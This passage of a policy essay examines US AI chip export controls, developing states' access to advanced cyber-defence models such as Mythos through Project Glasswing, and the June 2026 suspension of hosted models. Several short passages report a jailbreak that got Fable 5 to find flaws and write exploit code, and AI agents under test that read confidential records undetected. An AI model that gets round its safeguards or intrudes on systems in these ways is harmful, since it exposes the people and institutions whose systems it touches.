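The Bureau's main argument was about diversion, where chips sold to one buyer end up with another who was not allowed to buy them. It pointed to Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries, and argued that some risk remains even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally.

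Later events support the Bureau on this point. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese companies were evading American controls, in some cases through Southeast Asia. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* reported that Malaysia began requiring permits the following month for American AI chips entering or leaving the country. The Japan Times' *Malaysia controls AI chip exports as U.S. targets China smuggling* (2025) reported that exporters there must give 30 days' notice and tell the government if they have reason to suspect misuse. According to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary said in November 2026 that several federal agencies wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a list of suspected smugglers. This evidence does not show how many chips are diverted or prove that Megaspeed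 smuggled any.

A company that cannot buy chips may also be able to rent them. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that it was looking into reports that a Chinese company had trained language models on servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia. If the company only rented the servers, it may not have broken any American rule. The Bureau had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Diffusion Rule would have partly closed this gap by requiring top-tier buyers to promise not to rent outsiders enough capacity to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold.

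The Bureau also wanted to know where large clusters were and who was using them, since each additional site that can train a powerful model is another to monitor. But the caps applied to each country separately, while the danger adds up across countries. If all 120 middle-tier countries had filled their allowances, they would have had about 6 million H100s in total, equivalent to thirty Colossuses, and each country could have crossed the 10²⁶ threshold on its own territory. The rule would have made the sites smaller and easier to find, but might not have reduced their number.

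The Bureau wanted advanced AI to spread in stages, so that people had time to learn what each generation of models could do and develop safeguards before the largest clusters and most advanced weights were everywhere. This was perhaps the best argument for the rule from a developing state's point of view. In the toy model, a staged spread would lower δ, the danger each grant of access adds, and every country would benefit.

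But the Bureau also wanted to keep the United States in the lead, which it treated as part of national security. American companies with a universal authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home. This requirement does nothing to stop smuggling from a warehouse in Malaysia, although it may make the chips safer from theft. More importantly, the rule did not limit the size of clusters in the United States. It addressed the danger that might come from spreading AI, but not p₀, the danger that frontier developers already create. A developing state could accept the whole argument about diversion and still object that the United States was asking it to hold back for everyone's safety while not holding back itself.

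Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that it would stifle competition without making the United States safer, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia sells the chips, so it has a commercial interest in opposing the rule. The Washington think tank CSIS, a more disinterested critic, argues in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that middle-tier countries would turn to open-source AI, where China is the most prolific contributor, and that a rule meant to preserve American leadership might therefore give that leadership to China. It adds that the rule would do considerable damage to countries such as Indonesia, India and Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026.

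If CSIS is right, the rule could also have made the world less safe by pushing countries from hosted models towards open-weight ones. But every middle-tier country could still get hosted access, so the pressure to switch may have been weaker than CSIS supposes.

The fixed cap would also have tightened over time. TrendForce, citing CSIS, notes that as chips improve, fewer fit under the same limit. A country's cap was larger than a single authorised company's allowance in early 2025, but would have been less than a sixth of it by 2027.

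The Group of 77 objected to restrictions on technology in May 2026, when the Diffusion Rule no longer had any effect. Malaysia, a middle-tier country, responded to American pressure by policing its own trade. An analyst quoted by Wong thought that its trade ministry was trying to keep the country from becoming a target of export controls, but it became one anyway.

### What replaced the caps

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, before exporters had to comply with most of it. The Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). By July, American policy had shifted from limiting how much AI other countries could have to trying to ensure that they used American AI, and President Trump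 ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of it, including chips, data centres, models and applications.

The next change, in January, favoured China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case instead of refusing them by default. Haiti and South Sudan, which had shared the bottom tier with China, did not get the same change. This difference is hard to explain if the policy was based on danger, because China was the main reason for the controls. It makes more sense as trade policy, because China is a far larger market for chips than Haiti.

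In early 2026 the Commerce Department also worked on a new global rule that would reportedly have tied large chip purchases to investment in the United States. The department denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The department reportedly withdrew the draft in March.

The replacement came on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later and formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including the national caps, the small-order exception, the authorised operators and the control on weights, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule has two main parts, one about renting and one about particular countries.

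The part about renting applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 750 H100s, according to a calculation relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the data centre won't say who its customers are, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. The rule can also cover chips that are already installed, since an operator abroad must get American permission if it later starts to rent that much capacity to such a company, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre in Nairobi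 that bought its chips lawfully would need this permission before it took on a Chinese customer that large.

The rule's country provision requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Exports to about 40 other countries already required one, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Bureau considers the risk of chips being diverted through the five countries unacceptable, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. All five except Singapore are developing states.

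Most developing states are better off under this arrangement than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule. A buyer in Ghana now faces no national cap and generally needs no licence, as long as neither its owner nor its large customers are based in an embargoed country. But a university in São Paulo is worse off, because it apparently now needs a licence for a hundred H100s, which it could have bought as a small order under the Diffusion Rule.

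Officials will decide applications for the five countries case by case, considering how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with the Bureau, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. In principle this is fairer than a cap that treats Rwanda and Switzerland alike, because a government can improve its position through its own actions. But Washington alone decides whether it has improved. The Commerce Department also says it will consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, so a Thai furniture maker could face trade restrictions because of a smuggler's offence.

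Companies with American headquarters don't need the new licence, although Katten notes that they must report to the Bureau every month. If two identical data centres in Malaysia had an American and a Malaysian owner, only the Malaysian owner would have to apply for permission to buy chips. The difference has a security reason, since the Bureau can punish an American company much more easily than a foreign one. But it also gives American companies an advantage over local ones in the countries where a local industry was growing, and it is likely to deepen the dependence that the Group of 77 complains about.

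### What barriers do to countries in between

Economists have a more optimistic account of countries like Malaysia, which trade with both the United States and China. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models three blocs. One is aligned with the United States, one with China, and the third is made up of "connector" economies, which are politically closer to each of the big blocs than the big blocs are to each other. The model assumes that households within each bloc differ in income and wealth, and that prices adjust slowly.

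Moving AI capital between any two blocs X and Y meets a friction, κ (kappa), given by

κ = κ̄(1 + γG)

where κ̄ is the friction between two blocs with no political distance between them, G is the political distance between X and Y, and γ (gamma) is how strongly distance adds to friction. To take some invented numbers, let κ̄ be 5 and γ be 1. If the distance between the two big blocs is 3, the friction between them is 20. If the connector's distance from each of them is 0.5, the friction on each side is only 7.5. Even after both steps, going through the connector costs 15 instead of 20, and the connector can keep some of the saving.

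In the model, barriers between the two big blocs make AI capital more expensive for the bloc that lags in AI, while the connectors gain from handling the flows between the blocs. Their gain is largest when the world is moderately divided and shrinks when the division becomes extreme, because both blocs then turn inwards and less flows between them.

This is probably too optimistic for AI chips. In the model, friction between the United States and Malaysia depends only on the political distance between them, not on what Malaysia does with China. But in the November 2026 rule, Washington raised the barrier to Malaysia because it believed that chips and computing power were flowing on to China. Some of what the model counts as a connector's profit is what the Bureau calls diversion, and that profit is at risk once the Bureau notices. The model may be a better guide to things that Washington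 doesn't try to control, such as factories that make cooling equipment for data centres.

The definition of a connector is also purely political. A low-income country on good terms with both Washington and Beijing would qualify even without data centres or a reliable electricity supply, but it would have nothing to sell to either side. The model is about income, so it does not count the risks that a diverted chip might create for a fourth country.

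Those risks give a developing state reason to care about diversion, whatever it thinks of American motives. If a cluster in its territory can train a dangerous model, its own people are at risk too, and it can hardly ask foreign developers to be accountable if it does not know who is renting computing power at home. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Washington had been pressing for similar disclosure, but a Malaysian government that cared only about protecting Malaysians would want the same information.

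## Access to advanced models for cyber defence

Cyber defence is the clearest case in which access to AI can lower the risk a state bears. The effect of a chip shipment on safety is hard to judge, because the same chips can run a clinic's chatbot or train a dangerous model. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. A bank can use one to find and repair flaws in its own systems before criminals exploit them, but criminals who find a flaw first can break in before the bank knows about it. A state without such a model has to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in the software it runs.

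In the toy model, access for cyber defence increases d, the reduction in everyday damage at home. It might also push δ, the danger that each grant of access adds for everyone, below zero, because fixing widely used software removes a way to attack anyone who uses it.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

A software flaw stays dangerous until people have finished four jobs. Someone has to discover it and then triage it, which means checking that it is real, judging how serious it is and reporting it to whoever maintains the software. The maintainer then writes and tests a patch (corrected code). Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the patch.

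In 2026, security companies found two critical flaws in PHP, an open-source language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and Wiz independently found both, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) of 25 October. PHP's developers released patches on 21 October, after a two-month response. Palo Alto Networks, whose security products also contained the flaws, had not yet shipped its own fix that week, so an agency that relied on those products could not patch them, however skilled its staff were.

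In Nepal, banks and government agencies took affected websites offline as a precaution, according to Nepali Times' *Is your money safe when banks go AI?*. Nobody reported a breach. But taking a bank's website offline is an expensive way to protect it, and banks can't do it often.

A poorly staffed agency can fall behind at each step. It may have no tool for finding flaws and no list of the software it runs, so it can't tell whether a warning applies to it. The contractor who wrote its payroll system may have gone out of business. Even when a patch arrives, someone has to test it before it is installed, because a bad patch can stop salary payments just as an attack can.

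Installing patches quickly matters more than it used to, because a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose attackers need 14 days to turn a new patch into a working attack on machines that don't have it yet. A bank that installs patches in two days is safe, while a ministry that takes 30 days is exposed for 16 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the bank is exposed for one day and the ministry for 29. These numbers are invented, but the trend towards faster attacks is real. Google found at least one criminal or state-backed operation that no longer needs a human to turn a patch into an attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) of 22 November.

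Better discovery of vulnerabilities elsewhere in the world can also leave a slow installer worse off, because it increases the number of patches. A team that can test and install 20 patches a month keeps up if 15 arrive. If AI-assisted discovery raises that to 30, the team falls 10 further behind every month and has 120 uninstalled patches after a year, each of which attackers can study to learn how to get in. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of the risks to organisations that can't keep pace with faster patching.

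Installing patches quickly doesn't help when attackers find the flaw first. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's vCenter, a program for managing servers, for more than two months before a patch existed. Only a defender who found the flaw earlier could have prevented that.

### How exposed developing states are

In May 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* that emerging and developing economies "may be disproportionately exposed" because attackers may go where defences are weaker, but it gave no figures for this. It was more definite about the financial system as a whole, where banks share so much software and so many service providers that one flaw could hit many of them at once. A later IMF note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian,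 Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), likewise focuses less on new types of attack than on how fast and widely familiar ones could spread.

The World Bank's *Finance and Prosperity 2026* (2026), a report on the financial sectors of low- and middle-income countries, contains figures on cybersecurity that are easy to misread. The usual summary is that 77% of the developing economies with the highest financial-sector risk have weak cybersecurity capacity, against 12% of high-income countries. *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, gives this summary.

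The World Bank's *Major trends shaping finance in emerging markets today* makes clear that the 77% covers only developing economies whose financial sectors are already at high risk. The 12% covers high-income countries in general, including those with very safe banks. So the comparison does not show that developing countries are six times as likely to have weak cyber defences. For example, if 26 out of 100 developing economies were at high risk, 20 of those would have weak defences. If 30% of the other 74 did too, the share for all 100 would be about 42%, still far above 12% but well below 77%.

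The 77% figure does show that fragile banks and weak cyber defences tend to occur in the same countries. A cyberattack on a bank is most likely to cause a banking crisis if the bank was already in trouble, so weak cyber defences are more dangerous in these countries.

Shortages of money and staff explain much of the weakness. Latin America and the Caribbean, Mexico and India each spend about $1 per person on cybersecurity, while the United States and Canada spend about $30, a World Bank economist said in Infobae's *Centroamérica y el Caribe, bajo la lupa* (2026). Lower wages explain only part of the gap, since security software is not thirty times cheaper in Guatemala. PressAfrik's *Afrique subsaharienne* cites an estimate from *Finance and Prosperity 2026* that sub-Saharan Africa is short of 100,000 cybersecurity professionals. Bhutan's national response team handled around 1,200 incidents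 between 2016 and 2023, or about three a week, according to eTrade for all's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience in Developing Countries*. A team used to that pace would struggle with hundreds of AI-generated warnings.

Some institutions do not notice intrusions. According to Nepali Times, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents under test had entered live systems at Indian organisations and read confidential records, and the organisations had not detected them. This is the same kind of imposed risk as in the Australian case, but here it fell on a developing state.

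### Flaws that only local defenders will look for

When PHP's developers fix a flaw, everyone who runs PHP can install the fix for free. A health ministry in Malawi therefore benefits when the maintainers of widely used software can use an advanced model to fix flaws, even if nobody in Malawi has access to one. For flaws of this kind, a developing state has much more reason to seek access for the maintainers than for itself.

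A repair protects a ministry only once it reaches the ministry's own systems. In November 2026 SonicWall told customers to immediately replace an older generation of its firewalls, which are devices that filter a network's traffic. An agency that cannot afford new ones cannot do that. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said more generally that patching costs money and that countries need room in their budgets for it (Stan, 2026, *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*).

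No software company in California, however, is going to look for flaws in local systems, such as a tax portal that a contractor in Lilongwe wrote for one ministry. Nor will it check whether a hospital has left the default password on an otherwise secure program. Many of these systems belong to governments, and cyber incidents in emerging markets affect public administration more than any other sector, according to the World Bank's *Beyond just IT*. In 2022 attackers crippled more than 20 government agencies, including the finance ministry, in Costa Rica, then a middle-income country. The attack lasted nearly two months, according to Vergara Cobos's *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (2024). It shows how much damage an attack on a government can do, but not that a better model would have found the weakness that let the attackers in.

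Local systems have had some protection until now because outsiders usually cannot read their code. The IMF notes that closed, specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source software, but it expects this protection to erode quickly. Small targets have also been protected because attacking them isn't worth the effort. If robbing a provincial bank would take a skilled criminal a week worth $5,000 and yield only $2,000, he leaves the bank alone. If a model can do the same work for $50, that bank and thousands like it become worth robbing.

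Developing states therefore have the strongest case for their own access when they need it to protect systems that nobody else uses. If their defenders get a model only when attackers do, both will start searching those systems for vulnerabilities at the same time.

### Project Glasswing

The largest known programme of restricted defensive access is Project Glasswing, which the American company Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The organisations included Microsoft, Google, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

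On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that every partner has to meet security requirements and maintains code that an attacker could use to do catastrophic damage. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

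This test is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a small number of partners, but it favours software used worldwide and countries with large populations. Only about a dozen developing states have at least 100 million people. An attack that shut down every bank in Rwanda would affect about 14 million, so Rwanda's payment system would look like a low priority even though it matters as much to Rwandans as India's does to Indians. Anthropic applied the figure to most partners but not all.

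Alliances may also have affected who got access. Anthropic's chief executive said the company meant to work with officials to defend the United States and its allies, and British banks had access by the end of April, according to Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund*. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described most of the world as shut out, and reported fears that governments and central banks would come to depend on American companies for their security.

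India seems to be the only developing state that press reports named among the countries in the June expansion. The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that several government bodies were understood to have access, including CERT-In and the centre that protects critical infrastructure such as banking and power. Business Standard's *Select Indian entities get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reported that fewer than ten Indian organisations had access.

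What happened next is less clear. On 3 July, after an American order suspended foreign access and cut partners off, the top official at India's IT ministry said that India was still negotiating with the United States to get into Glasswing. According to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), ministry sources said in early November that CERT-In now had access and would start experimenting slowly, to avoid doing more harm than the problem it was trying to solve. So even India, with its huge software industry, apparently took five months to go from the first reports of access to the first cautious tests.

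Those months mattered because Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If the lower figure is right, CERT-In began testing about a month before other companies would have such models. Meanwhile, the same IT ministry official said that models India already had could do 60–70% of the testing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). That is one official's estimate, and the remaining 30–40% may well include the flaws that are hardest to find. But it suggests that a country left out of Glasswing could do a lot of useful work with models anyone can buy.

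Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 partners are at most 0.1% of that number.

### The case against wider access

The obvious objection is that attackers can use the same model. The IMF noted that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, even when used by non-experts. A government agency that gets the model to protect its tax portal could also use it to attack a neighbouring state's portal or the phones of local journalists. Providers can monitor for this, but a search for flaws looks much the same whether the user intends to fix them or exploit them. Anthropic admitted in June that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

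Each new partner also increases the risk of a leak. If every partner independently had a 0.1% chance each year of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% a year with 50 partners and 18% with 200. The true rate is unknown, and it could be much higher than average for poorly defended agencies, yet these are the agencies that need help.

Partners apparently use Mythos remotely and do not hold its weights, so a thief would get only an account, which Anthropic could close once it noticed the theft. Rich partners can have security failures too. Help Net Security reported that in November 2026 somebody inserted a program that steals login details into two releases of an official software package from Microsoft, one of Glasswing's first partners. Ghana's government could fairly ask to face the same security test that Microsoft had to pass, and nothing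 stricter.

The most serious objection, at least for a state with few engineers, is that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them, as Anthropic itself says. The September figures below are from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who has followed the project's public records. The November figures are from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

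| Glasswing findings | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total that Anthropic claimed | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in its public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In about two months, total findings grew by nearly 12,000, while recorded fixes grew by 15. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all findings, but this is a harsh measure because nobody had yet checked most of the findings. About 4% of the findings that had reached maintainers were fixed. Partners may also have fixed flaws in their own products that the ledger doesn't record, so the true number of fixes is probably higher.

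The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects early on, and reviewers confirmed over 90% of the 1,752 serious findings they checked, Capacity reported. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. He found that 19 of these were not security flaws and confirmed six, all of low severity. One project's results are weak evidence about the others, but every false alarm takes up a maintainer's time, and many maintainers are volunteers.

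A small agency would face the same problem with its own systems. If a model produced 500 possible flaws and each took two hours to check, one person would need nearly six months of full-time work to check them all, before any repairs began. The agency would also have to keep its list of real but unrepaired flaws secure, because the list would be nearly as useful to an attacker as the model that found them.

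Models can also do some of the later work. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos to write patches, and Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish testing them. This saves time for an agency that can test the patches itself, but an agency without testers would risk running code that has not been fully tested.

Some of the best protection doesn't need an advanced model. The IMF assumes that attackers will eventually get through, and recommends controls that stop a break-in from spreading, along with plans for a quick recovery. A ministry that keeps its backups offline and its payroll on a separate network may gain more from that than from an account with Anthropic. But these measures can also be costly, and they limit the damage a flaw can cause without fixing the flaw itself.

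None of this justifies leaving attackers to find the weaknesses in local systems first, but it does affect who should have the model. If each of 130 developing states had one vetted national team, Glasswing would grow from 200 partners to 330, and the chance of a leak in the example above would rise from 18% to 28% a year. Ten regional teams would raise it only to 19%, and each could employ more engineers than most poor countries could afford alone. But a government would then have to show the weaknesses of its tax and payment systems to a team that its neighbours help to run, and some governments would rather risk being hacked.

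## Hosted models that a foreign government can switch off

A national or regional cyber team that uses a hosted model depends on a foreign company for every request. The model runs on the company's servers, and the team receives only the answers. Because the weights never leave those servers, the company can check a request before the model answers it, keep a record of it, close the team's account or withdraw the model from everyone at once. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in one evening, on the orders of the US government.

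### How a provider controls a hosted model

One of the two was Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to the model that Project Glasswing's partners first received, but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. The company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

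This caution also means that innocent users have requests blocked. Suppose people send a million requests a day, of which 100 are attempts at serious misuse. A filter that catches 99% of those attempts and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else will stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but any filter for something rare has this problem. A programmer in Accra repairing a hospital's booking system may have some of her requests blocked, and she has no say in how strict the filter is.

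Filters also miss things, so Anthropic stores what customers send to Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A health ministry's questions about its patients could therefore be stored for a month on servers the ministry doesn't control.

A provider can go further and give customers only the finished work. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic argues that the risk drops sharply when users receive a patch or a security alert instead of using the model directly. In August 2026 the company made Mythos 5 available through its security product, according to its announcement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A bank that receives only patches can't easily use the model to attack another bank, but it also can't use it on software the provider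 didn't plan for, such as a payroll program unknown outside the country.

These controls are the main reason to think δ is low for hosted access, but they also make the customer dependent on the provider. A provider can cut off a hospital in the same way as a criminal, and no technical arrangement removes its power over the hospital while keeping its power over the criminal.

The toy model can include this risk. Let s be the chance that a state loses access, and c the harm it suffers if that happens after its clinics and offices have come to rely on the model. Access is then worth b + d − sc to the state, before counting any extra danger. If b + d is 5, as before, and c is 30, access is worth having only while s is below one in six. The harm c is likely to grow with time, because a clinic can go back to its old forms after using a model for a month, but after five years it may not employ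 anyone who remembers them.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its national-security export controls, and that the order covered foreigners inside the United States too, including Anthropic's own employees. The order did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models on. The affected users included the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

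The concern was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published its order, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Most of what the public knows about the reasons for the order therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger.

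Anthropic objected that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which defenders do every day. It said the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the demonstration of how to exploit one. It also argued that nobody could release a new model if the government held every developer to this standard. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

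If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension did very little to limit attackers, who could have used Kimi instead. But officials could not be sure of that on 12 June. The model was powerful and only three days old, and they had a report that someone had got past its safeguards. Pausing access for a few days to find out how far the trick went would have been reasonable. A pause for foreigners alone is much harder to justify, since the trick would work just as well for a criminal in the United States. Leicht's explanation in *The Moonshot* (2026) is that the administration wanted to shut the model down for domestic reasons and export controls were the strongest tool it had at short notice. He thinks officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies.

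A developing state that asks for protection should want somebody to be able to shut off a hosted model. If criminals had been using Fable 5 to empty bank accounts in Ghana, Ghanaians would have been glad that Anthropic could stop them in an evening. But Ghana can fairly object that the order was based on nationality, that the US government alone decided on it, and that nobody had to give Ghana's government a reason.

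Access came back in stages, and Americans came first.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and a small group of vetted partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Nobody |
| 26 June | More than 100 American organisations approved for Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | The public worldwide (Fable 5) |
| 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency confirmed to have Mythos 5 |
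| Early November | India's CERT-In reported to have access to Mythos |

The government did not explain publicly how it chose the American organisations whose access it restored on 26 June (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company had also promised American officials earlier access to its most capable future models and more information about misuse. The Commerce Secretary reserved the right to bring back a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Reuters in TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*.

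Foreign partners did not automatically regain access to Mythos 5 when the controls ended. A notice on Anthropic's site on 1 July said that access to both models was restored, but the company's fuller announcement on 30 June said it was still working with the government on access for international partners. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that foreign institutions had remained uncertain about their access. The EU's agency, ENISA, got the model more than three months after Anthropic first signalled that it would, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Talks over ENISA's access were already slow before the order, so the suspension explains only part of the delay. A low-income state that asked for the same access would have much less to bargain with than the EU, which has 27 members and its own AI law.

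OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was also affected. On 26 June the company said it had delayed the full public launch at the US government's request and would limit access to a small group of vetted partners. Washington later dropped this restriction too. The harm was smaller because nobody abroad lost a tool they were already using. But a request to delay a launch is much less visible than an order to withdraw a model, and foreign governments may never hear about some of these requests.

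### How people outside the United States responded

Most developing states lost little in June. The Financial Times obtained a list of countries with access to Mythos, and India was the only developing state on it, according to Bug.hr's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*. The others lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks, and their users could switch to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the meantime.

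In response, Indian officials kept negotiating for Mythos in July while pointing out how much they could do with the models they already had. Indian business also has a lot at stake. Tata Consultancy Services, one of the country's largest technology firms, has an agreement with Anthropic to provide its Claude models to 50,000 Tata Consultancy Services employees in 56 countries. The firm will also build products on Claude for banks, hospitals and public agencies. A health ministry could therefore come to depend on Claude without signing anything with Anthropic, and discover that dependence only when its contractor's product stopped working.

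Public responses from governments in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia are hard to find. In the Philippines, the Inquirer's *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* reported that earlier export controls had mostly concerned chips and computing infrastructure, while this order treated access to the models themselves as a matter of national security. This was a change, because the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule had not restricted hosted access. The order apparently did not put Thailand's cyber response team, ThaiCERT, off foreign models. In August, its *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) publicised the new ways to use Mythos 5.

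In February, Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) had already described this risk, using a hypothetical Latin American country that runs its power grid, ports and soy exports on AI services from foreign cloud companies. In a diplomatic dispute, the country could lose updates or the services themselves. The June order was in one way more worrying, because it required no dispute with any of the affected countries.

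Andrew Bloster, a manager at the software-security firm Black Duck, said security leaders around the world were now wary of relying on models that somebody could pull from the global market, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. This is one manager's impression and does not show that many customers have left.

The next suspension could be worse for foreigners. In June, Americans lost the models too, so Washington had powerful users at home who wanted them back. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to determine their users' nationality. With such controls, providers could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. A bank in Nairobi would then lose access while banks in New York kept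 theirs, and Washington would be under less pressure at home to restore it quickly.

### What the gap between models means for a poor state

How much a state should fear being cut off depends on what else it could use. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) build four scenarios that vary in how fast frontier AI improves and in the size of what they call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap substitutes such as open-source models. They write for middle powers, countries with some industry or influence to bargain with, but both variables matter just as much to a country like Malawi.

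Winter-Levy and colleagues call the combination of fast progress and a large gap "Chokepoint World". In this scenario, one or a few companies have systems that others can't easily copy, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies push to restrict the best models. They think the best option for some middle powers is to control something in the AI supply chain that Washington needs. Malawi has no chip-equipment industry to bargain with. A mineral producer might do better, but only if buyers couldn't easily get the mineral elsewhere. Poor states would also need advanced models for defence most in this scenario, because anyone who obtained one could attack systems far weaker than their own. A poor state might have to settle for asking the countries and companies with access to share patches and warnings.

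The other scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". Judging by its name, "Tiered Access" is probably the scenario with slower progress and a large gap. Malawi would still need permission to use the best models, but it would have more time to negotiate and train staff, and last year's model would stay useful for longer.

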